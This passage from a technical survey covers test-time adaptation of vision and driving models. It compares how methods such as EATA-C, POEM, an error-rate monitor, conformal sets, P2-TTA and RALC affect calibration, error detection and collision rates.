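Setting $\lambda$ to 0 keeps the source prediction, and setting it to 1 replaces that prediction with the new estimate. If the source model gives road a probability of 0.60 and the class averages give it 0.20, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives 0.38. The prediction then changes to sidewalk, with a confidence of only 0.62.

GAIN sets $\lambda$ for each image by estimating how much the correction would reduce the log loss. The estimate uses a more cautious version of $q$ that allows for errors in the class averages. These errors are larger for classes with few reliable examples. On ImageNet-C, this rule for setting $\lambda$ did better than simpler ones.

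| How much of the correction to apply | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 44.2% | 5.4% |
| All | 58.6% | 11.2% |
| Half, for every image | 59.7% | 8.9% |
| According to the source model's entropy | 58.9% | 8.4% |
| According to estimated gain (GAIN) | 61.9% | 6.0% |

Over ten passes through the corruptions, accuracy stayed near 62.5% and ECE near 6.5%. However, ECE was 11.4% with one image per batch, compared with 6.3% for batches of 16.

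The same experiments show how much ECE can depend on how researchers run a method. ROID had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 60.7%, which is possible only if its average confidence was close to zero. The likely cause is how the published code scales its outputs, which a temperature could easily correct. CoTTA had an ECE of 7.5%, far below the 27.6% that Tan and colleagues measured with a transformer, but it was only one point more accurate than the source model, so it had hardly adapted.

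### When every check supports the wrong class

All these methods rely on signs of uncertainty in the model or its history, so they can do little when a wrong prediction is stable. Suppose snow makes a sidewalk look like road, the source model gives road a probability of 0.95, and adaptation has raised it to 0.99. The details in the table are invented, but they follow the rules of each method.

| Method | What it finds | Effect |
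|---|---|---|
| EATA-C | The full network and the thinned copy both predict road | Training lowers the entropy further |
| COME | The logits are large, so $u$ is low | Confidence can stay high |
| Certainty regularizer | Entropy is low and the logits are large | The pseudo-label "road" stays sharp |
| PETAL | The source weights already predict road | The penalty pulls the model back towards 0.95 |
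| SICL | All 20 restyled versions and 5 of 20 distorted ones give road | Confidence falls to 0.75 |
| ZAEC | The unadapted model was almost as certain | Confidence falls to 0.95 |
| GAIN | Earlier snowy sidewalks have shifted the average for road | Little or no correction |

The checks fail together because they are not independent. A thinned copy has the same training and mostly the same weights as the full network, and a restyled image still contains the same snow. SICL lowers the confidence most here, but it would lower the confidence of a correct prediction just as much if the changes affected it in the same way.

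EATA-C can still improve calibration overall. Suppose 1,000 predictions all have a confidence of 0.90 and 300 are wrong. The network and its thinned copy disagree on 200 of them, including 150 of the errors. If training lowers the confidence of these 200 to 0.40 and raises that of the other 800 to 0.97, ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and the number of errors at or above 0.90 confidence halves. But confidence in the 150 errors on which both networks agree rises from 0.90 to 0.97. Researchers with labelled test data could measure this risk by counting how many errors the thinned copy repeats.

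### Lower ECE and better ranking

A planner with a confidence threshold needs correct predictions to score higher than wrong ones. Lower ECE does not guarantee this, because a model that gives every prediction the same confidence can have an ECE of zero.

Of the methods here, COME has the most direct evidence on ranking. Zhang, Bian and colleagues report average false positive rates for a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, with a restart before each corruption. The false positive rate is the share of correct predictions that a threshold would reject if it caught 95% of the errors.

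| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| TENT | 52.8% | 70.1% |
| TENT with COME | 61.2% | 66.5% |
| EATA | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| EATA with COME | 64.5% | 63.8% |

TENT raised accuracy but made errors slightly harder to detect, and adding COME made them easier to detect again. Confidence still separated correct predictions from errors poorly in every case. With COME added to TENT, the threshold would accept roughly 20 correct predictions and 2 errors out of 100 images, but reject about 41 correct predictions. A vehicle relying on it would therefore ignore most of its model's correct predictions.

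COME helped more when half the images showed objects from unknown classes, lowering TENT's average false positive rate from 68.3% to 61.6%, compared with 66.3% for the source model. This test is relevant to driving because vehicles also encounter objects outside the training classes. However, the study does not report ECE, so it does not show whether the confidence scores became more accurate.

The evidence for the other methods is less direct. Tan and colleagues report accuracy and ECE for EATA-C but no measure of ranking. ZAEC uses a different temperature for each image, so it can change how predictions rank by confidence. It lowered TPT's average NLL on five ImageNet datasets from 1.67 to 1.60 without changing any predicted classes, so the probabilities improved, but NLL does not separate calibration from ranking. SICL was better than rival corrections at detecting images from unknown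 datasets, which is a different task from detecting errors on known classes.

### What researchers have tried on driving data

EATA-C appears to be the only one of these methods with published results on street scenes, which come from the ten rounds of Cityscapes-to-ACDC adaptation. Tan and colleagues did not report ECE there, and they switched off both the entropy term and the filters because some classes are much more common than others. The result supports the agreement loss, but the part of EATA-C that deliberately lowers confidence remains untested on driving data. DA-Cal's learned temperature maps did lower ECE on ACDC, but they were trained before deployment with labelled source images.

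Using the other corrections in a vehicle would raise new problems. If a network takes 50 milliseconds per image, SICL's 40 extra runs would take about two seconds one after another. Its content factor may also suit segmentation poorly, because it would lower confidence in road pixels obscured by noise even when the model could correctly recognize them from their position in the image.

ZAEC needs only one extra run, but its reference would be much weaker in bad weather. The unadapted street models that Li and colleagues tested on ACDC were badly overconfident, so restoring such a model's original uncertainty would also restore much of its overconfidence.

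## Alarms, acceptance tests and outside feedback, from 2024

Correcting a model's confidence does not reveal when adaptation has failed, and a vehicle has no labels to check its predictions against. Since 2024, researchers have proposed alarms meant to detect failure and tests that accept or reject individual updates. A few of these methods use feedback from sources other than the model's own confidence.

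### A bet that nothing has changed

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, detect changed conditions with an imaginary bet. Their method, POEM, first records the entropies of the source model's predictions on unlabelled source images. For each new input $j$, it then calculates $u_j$, the share of those entropies that are no higher than the new prediction's. If the new prediction is less certain than 70% of the source predictions, $u_j$ is 0.7. If conditions haven't changed, $u_j$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5.

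A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on whether the next $u$ will be above or below 0.5:

$$S_j = S_{j-1}\,\big[1 + \epsilon_j\,(u_j - 0.5)\big], \qquad S_0 = 1$$

The number $\epsilon_j$, between −2 and 2, sets the direction and size of the bet. POEM learns it from earlier inputs and must set it before $u_j$ is known. With $\epsilon_j = 1$, a $u$ of 0.7 raises the wealth by 20% and a $u$ of 0.3 lowers it by 20%. If fog keeps $u$ at 0.7, the wealth at this setting passes 100 after 26 inputs. If nothing has changed, gains and losses cancel on average however $\epsilon_j$ is chosen.

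Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, limits how often a fair game can make the bettor rich:

$$P\big(S_j \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } j\big) \le \alpha$$

If nothing has changed, the wealth therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the stream is. An ordinary statistical test with a 1% false alarm rate, repeated on ten frames a second, would give a false alarm about every ten seconds.

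The alarm is sensitive. The wealth of a bettor monitoring an unadapted ResNet-50 grew to as much as $10^{200}$ on slightly brightened ImageNet photographs but stayed below 1 on unaltered ones.

In a car, however, the 1% limit would probably not hold. It requires that earlier inputs don't help predict the next $u$, but in video, earlier frames help a lot. A car waiting at a crowded junction might produce a $u$ near 0.7 for hundreds of frames, and the bettor's winnings would grow large although neither the weather nor the camera had changed. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a new mix of classes can also trigger unnecessary adaptation. The bet can also miss changes, because it is only on the average of $u$. If a new condition makes half the predictions more certain and the other half less certain, the average may stay at 0.5.

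### Why POEM matches entropies

TENT lowers entropy even on familiar images, where the model needs no adaptation. POEM uses the bet to decide whether entropy should fall, rise or stay the same. It converts each $u$ into a target position

$$\tilde{u}_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon_j u_j^2 + \left(1 - \tfrac{\epsilon_j}{2}\right) u_j$$

and trains the model towards the entropy at that position among the source values. With $\epsilon_j = 1$, a prediction at 0.70 gets a target of 0.595, so training makes it slightly more certain. With $\epsilon_j = -1$, which means that recent predictions have been more certain than on source data, a prediction at 0.30 gets a target of 0.405 and becomes less certain. When $\epsilon_j$ is zero, the target equals the current entropy and the model stays as it is.

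A small simulation shows how entropy minimization and entropy matching differ. Two classes have measurements centred on −1 and 1, and the best boundary between them is at 0. Even when the data didn't change, entropy minimization moved the boundary until the classifier gave every point the same class, because points far from the boundary get confident predictions. Entropy matching left the boundary near 0. When all the measurements shifted by 1, matching moved the boundary with them and restored nearly all the accuracy, while minimization again gave every point the same class.

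Bar and colleagues also adapted real networks to ordinary ImageNet photographs and measured the ECE. The ResNet-50 in this test has group normalization.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| TENT | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| EATA | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| SAR | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| POEM | 2.4% | 1.0% |

Accuracy stayed within about 0.3 points of the source model's in every case, but TENT more than tripled the ResNet-50's calibration error in conditions where there was nothing to gain from adapting.

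On the most severe corruptions of ImageNet-C, POEM also raised the transformer's average accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA. But the ResNet-50's accuracy in snow fell from 40.3% to 21.6%. A model can reproduce the pattern of entropies it had on the source data while assigning the wrong classes.

Under a lasting shift, matching that pattern may also be the wrong goal for calibration. The transformer was right on 84.5% of ordinary photographs, and its confidence matched this well. If POEM fully restored the same pattern of confidence on the corrupted images, the model's average confidence would be about 84% while its accuracy was 67%, leaving it overconfident by about 17 points. POEM protects calibration in familiar conditions, but in bad weather it removes some uncertainty that is justified.

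### Monitoring the error rate without labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for the model's error rate, which an alarm based on changes in entropy does not measure. The monitor raises an alarm when a cautious estimate of the error rate during adaptation exceeds the source model's error rate on familiar data by more than a chosen tolerance, usually five percentage points.

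Since the true errors are unknown, the monitor needs a loss proxy, a quantity that it can calculate without labels and that tends to be high when a prediction is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues use one minus the confidence. The monitor flags every prediction whose proxy exceeds a threshold. Some flagged predictions are correct, so it subtracts the share of correct predictions that the threshold flagged on labelled source images. For the error rate, this gives

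$$\text{average error so far} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P(\text{flagged at step } k) \;-\; P(\text{flagged and correct on source data})$$

The monitor then lowers this estimate by a statistical margin to account for the limited number of inputs so far. In the experiments, the margins kept the chance of any false alarm during the whole stream to 20%, provided the inequality held.

The inequality assumes that, during adaptation, the share of predictions that are correct but flagged does not exceed the same share on source data plus the share of errors that the monitor fails to flag. The next table gives an invented example with an alarm level of 15% and no statistical margin.

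| | Source images | Fog: uncertain but mostly right | Snow: confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged but correct | 5% | 30% | 4% |
| Flagged and wrong | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong but not flagged | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| True error rate | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Monitor's minimum estimate | – | 35% | 7% |

In fog, the assumption fails, and the monitor raises an alarm although the error rate is acceptable. In snow, the error rate triples without triggering an alarm, even though the assumption holds. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the monitor can miss confident errors, which are the hardest for it to detect, without violating the guarantee.

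To reduce this problem, the monitor recalculates its threshold after every update. It runs the adapted model on 1,000 stored, labeled source images and chooses the threshold that best separates right from wrong predictions on those images. A fixed threshold would not work with TENT, because TENT lowers the model's uncertainty over time and the monitor would soon flag nothing.

### What the monitor detected, and how late

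Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with TENT, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. Under the most severe Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, it raised an alarm after fewer than 25 batches of 32 images with every method. It also detected the higher error rates on American school portraits, where the models were trained on photographs taken before 1970 and tested on later ones. It correctly raised no alarm on ordinary ImageNet photographs or on satellite images, where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. A simpler monitor that treated average uncertainty as the error rate gave a false alarm with CoTTA on ordinary photographs and missed the higher error rates on the portraits.

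The group also made TENT collapse by choosing a very large step size. After a few updates, the model assigned every image to one class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. The stored labelled images probably made the alarm possible. A collapsed model gets almost all of them wrong, so the best threshold flags nearly everything.

That protection requires more computation, because with batches of 32 the monitor has to process about 31 stored images for each new one. Using 100 stored images instead of 1,000 caused little or no extra delay.

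At ten frames a second, 25 batches last 80 seconds, in which a car at 60 miles per hour travels about two kilometres. The delay can also grow during a long drive, because the monitor averages the error rate over the entire stream. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 batches (53 minutes) and then jumps to 50%. Even without a statistical margin, the running average passes an alarm level of 15% only after another 143 batches (more than seven and a half minutes). Restarting the average regularly would shorten this delay, but after each restart the margin would again be as wide as it is for a short stream.

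Schirmer and colleagues say that the detection delays may be too long where late detection is harmful, and that checking the assumption requires labels. Their guarantee also assumes that inputs are independent, which video frames are not. None of their tests used driving data.

The monitor can track the Brier score as well as the error rate. This makes it one of the few label-free tools that respond to calibration, although the score also depends on accuracy. Engineers have to decide how to respond to an alarm. They could reset the model to its source weights, or take it out of service and retrain it.

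### Sets of possible classes

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by predicting a set of classes instead of one. It uses labelled source images to choose a threshold so that the set contains the true class in, for example, 90% of cases. This guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how differently the source and adapted models respond to stored source images and to new ones. The larger the difference, the more classes the set includes.

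In one comparison with a target of 90%, the standard method's sets included the true class only 37% of the time, while the indicator's sets included it 86% of the time. The average set grew from 0.5 classes (many sets were empty) to 9.3. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, the sets for CoTTA averaged 188. Sets that large reflect the model's uncertainty but give a planner little to act on.

The indicator also gives more weight to inputs with small sets during adaptation. This weighting lowered CoTTA's error on CIFAR-100-C from 36.4% to 32.3%, but confident errors can still get a high weight. Lyu and colleagues list the need for stored source images as a limitation, and they have not extended the indicator to individual pixels in segmentation.

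### Feedback that arrives seconds later

All these alarms use the model's own outputs. Trajectory forecasting, which predicts where other road users will go, has a better source of labels. If a model predicts that a cyclist will turn left, the sensors show a few seconds later whether the cyclist did. T4P, a forecasting method from 2024, trains the deployed model on such observed paths. These labels don't depend on the forecaster's confidence, but they do depend on the detector and tracker, so the model can't learn from a cyclist that the detector misses.

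Perception rarely gets such feedback because no sensor later provides the true class of a pixel, but a vehicle can measure how it moved. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (November 2026), Fang, Cui and colleagues used this motion to test updates to end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data into a planned path within one trainable system. An earlier method for such models, Centaur (2025), minimizes the entropy over groups of candidate paths and so relies on the model's confidence.

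The new method, P2-TTA, goes through five steps for each frame.

1. Calculate the average entropy of the perception outputs.
2. Run the model again on the previous frame and compare the position it predicts for the vehicle now with the position the vehicle has reached.
3. Take one gradient step on selected normalization parameters to reduce the sum of the entropy and the squared position error.
4. Limit each parameter to within 0.005 of a running average of its earlier values.
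5. Repeat the comparison from step 2 with the new parameters, and keep them only if the position error has fallen.

If $\hat{\theta}_t$ are the proposed parameters and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$ is the squared position error, the acceptance test is

$$\theta_t = \begin{cases} \hat{\theta}_t & \text{if } \mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}(\hat{\theta}_t) < \mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}(\theta_{t-1}) \\ \theta_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

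Suppose the model predicted from the last frame that the vehicle would move 5.0 m, but it moved 4.6 m. An update passes if it changes the prediction to 4.8 m but fails if it changes it to 5.1 m, no matter how confident it makes the perception outputs.

### Fewer collisions, for several possible reasons

Fang and colleagues tested the method in most detail on UniAD, an end-to-end model, using nuScenes images with heavy Gaussian noise. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit something, and the path error is the distance between the planned path and the one the vehicle took. Both are averages over one, two and three seconds ahead.

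| Method | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no adaptation | 0.94 m | 0.29% |
| Noisy images, no adaptation | 1.38 m | 0.95% |
| TENT, entropy only | 1.37 m | 0.94% |
| TENT, entropy and position error | 1.31 m | 0.88% |
| EATA, entropy and position error | 1.32 m | 0.74% |
| P2-TTA | 1.25 m | 0.72% |
| P2-TTA without the acceptance test | 1.28 m | 0.96% |

P2-TTA removed about a third of the collisions that the noise had added. Entropy minimization alone had almost no effect on the planned path, but adding the position error to TENT's loss helped.

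The benefit of the acceptance test by itself is uncertain, although the last row suggests that it prevents the collisions. When the group removed the running average and the limit on parameter changes along with the test, the collision rate was 0.81%, lower than with the test alone removed, so the parts of P2-TTA evidently depend on one another. EATA, which filters its inputs but has no acceptance test, reached 0.74%.

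Predicting the vehicle's motion more accurately also does not necessarily make driving safer. When the group trained on the position error without the entropy and kept all the safeguards, the path error fell to 1.29 m, but the collision rate rose to 0.99%, slightly above the unadapted model's. A vehicle's own position one frame later contains little information about a pedestrian on the pavement or a car in the next lane, so an update that makes the model miss that pedestrian can pass the test.

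The quality of the feedback depends on how accurately the vehicle knows its position. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues added motion blur and errors in position and heading. Adaptation recovered 57.5% of the lost path accuracy with typical errors of 1 m and 2 degrees, 3.9% with 2 m and 5 degrees, and none with 4 m and 10 degrees, though it still reduced collisions.

On clean images, the method reduced path errors by an average of 1.9% and collision rates by 3.4% across five driving models. A model trained only on Boston streets also improved in all three Singapore test districts. In one, its collision rate fell from 0.45% to 0.25%. Adaptation added 47 milliseconds per frame for UniAD.

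### A human driver as the reference

The nuScenes experiments used recordings of human driving, so the acceptance test compared the model's prediction with what a competent person did. This makes the recorded motion a useful label. If the model were steering, even a bad plan would predict the car's motion well, provided the car followed it accurately. The feedback would then be a poor measure of the plan's quality.

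The group ran a small test in which five models controlled a simulated car on ten routes under heavy noise. With adaptation, the overall driving score rose for all five. The number of routes with a collision fell from seven to four for one model, fell by one for two others, and stayed the same for the remaining two. With so few routes, a difference of one could be chance. Where the group had tried several settings, it reported the one with the best adapted score, which biases the comparison in favour of adaptation.

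The nuScenes tests also reset the model to its source weights at the start of every scene, which lasts about 20 seconds, so they provide no evidence about whether errors accumulate over an hour of driving. The limit in step 4 does not rule this out, because the running average moves with the model. The average gives each new value a weight of 0.2, so it can shift by up to 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 per update. If every update reaches the limit in the same direction, the average would shift by about 0.04 over the 40 or so labelled frames of a scene and by 1.0 over 1,000 updates, a large change for scale parameters that often start near 1.

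Fang and colleagues did not measure calibration. The loss still rewards confident perception outputs, and the acceptance test checks only the vehicle's position, so an update could pass the test even if it made the detector more overconfident.

### RALC: adopting only part of an update

An acceptance test that uses labels can give a firmer guarantee. *RALC* (Yin, November 2026) starts from an update that engineers have already made and selects which of its changes to use for each image. It aims to improve accuracy in rain and darkness without adding many errors in normal daytime scenes.

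Yin took three segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and fine-tuned them offline on 807 labelled ACDC images of bad weather and darkness. The main tests used a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights, and the models stayed fixed after that.

On each new image, RALC runs the original and updated models and finds the pixels where they disagree. It ranks these pixels by how much more confident the updated model is in its class than the original model is in its own. It uses this ranking to form a series of candidate sets, from all of these pixels down to none. It then uses the updated model's classes for pixels in the chosen set and the original model's classes for the rest of the image.

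To choose the set, RALC needs to limit the harm on an image without labels. Changing the class of one pixel can add at most one error, so the number of changed pixels is an upper limit on the added errors. RALC combines this limit with measurements on $n$ labelled normal images and picks the largest set that satisfies

$$S_n(\lambda) + |A(x,\lambda)| \le (n+1)\,\alpha$$

Here $\lambda$ is the position in the series of candidate sets, $|A(x,\lambda)|$ is the number of pixels that would change on the new image $x$, and $\alpha$ is the error budget per image. $S_n(\lambda)$ is the largest total of errors added on the $n$ labelled images at $\lambda$ or at any more cautious position.

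The main budget was about 9,694 pixels, or 1.05% of an image. With ten labelled images, the right-hand side is about 106,600 pixels. If a candidate rule added 40,000 errors in total on those images, RALC can apply it to a new image as long as it changes no more than about 66,600 pixels, compared with 9,694 if there were no labelled images.

### What the guarantee covers

RALC guarantees that the expected number of added errors on a normal image is at most $\alpha$, counting an image as zero if corrections outweigh new errors. The guarantee requires fixed models, a fixed adoption rule, and exchangeability between the labelled images and the new normal image, meaning that their order carries no information. It does not require calibrated confidence, and it still holds if confidence is a poor guide to which changes are right, although RALC then gains less accuracy.

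Yin tested the rule on BDD100K with 50 draws of ten labelled normal images each. The table gives the mIoU gain, in points, on 500 images of rain, snow, fog or night. The whole-image rule accepts or rejects the entire update for each image. The last column shows how much of the error budget RALC used on normal images.

| Model | Full update | Whole-image rule | RALC | Budget used by RALC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
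| SegFormer-B2 | 8.9 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 15% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Mask2Former | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 16% |

RALC kept between half and four fifths of the full update's gain, far more than the whole-image rule. It also added more errors on normal images, but when Yin adjusted both rules to add the same number, RALC was still 1.1 to 2.4 points better. With 250 labelled images, both rules adopted all three updates completely, so RALC is mainly useful when labels are scarce. It took 2.3 to 3.7 times as long per image as the updated model alone.

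The guarantee applies to an average, so single images can exceed the budget. On one normal image, RALC added 42,324 errors, more than four times the budget. The guarantee also lets corrections cancel new errors and counts every pixel equally, although a few hundred pixels of a cyclist matter more for planning than thousands at the edge of the sky. With SegFormer-B2, the intersection over union for riders in normal scenes fell from 35.5 to 21.3, although the model stayed well within the budget. This figure is imprecise because only 16 of the test images contained riders.

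The guarantee covers only normal daytime scenes, because the labelled images show only those. It does not limit the errors added in bad weather such as snow. The gains in the table were measured on one set of images and concern only the predicted classes. Yin did not test whether the changes made confidence more reliable.

### Validating a model that changes itself

As a model's weights change during driving, the tests engineers ran before deployment apply less to it. Two cars that start with the same software can end the day with different models.

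RALC's guarantee requires fixed models, and Yin states that a new model or scoring rule needs a new calibration. A car that updated its model on every frame would have to recalibrate each time. The new model would also depend on the images the car had just seen, which makes it harder to argue that the calibration images and the next one are exchangeable.

Engineers could instead validate the whole procedure, including the source weights, the update rule, the limits on change and the schedule of resets. They would run it on many long, labelled recordings and measure the worst results as well as the average. This is feasible only if the recordings cover the sequences of conditions that cars will meet, because the order of the images affects the final weights. Frequent resets make testing easier, since engineers can test many complete cycles of a model that resets every 20 seconds, while a single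 test of a model that adapts all day takes a day.

A car could also carry a small labelled test set. The risk monitor already runs the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source images after every update. The same images would reveal lost accuracy in familiar conditions within one update, without relying on the monitor's assumption about flagged predictions. They could also reveal rising overconfidence in those conditions, which none of the acceptance tests for driving models has checked. But they could miss errors in new conditions, because a model that has learned to label snowy pavement as "road" may still classify every clear-weather image correctly.

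The remaining option is to do the learning outside the car. Vehicles record difficult drives, and engineers adapt the model on them, label a sample, and release the new weights as an ordinary software update after testing. Calibration is then easy to measure, and a rule such as RALC can limit the harm if there are few labels. This approach is slower, so a car that encounters unfamiliar fog today has to drive through it with the old model.
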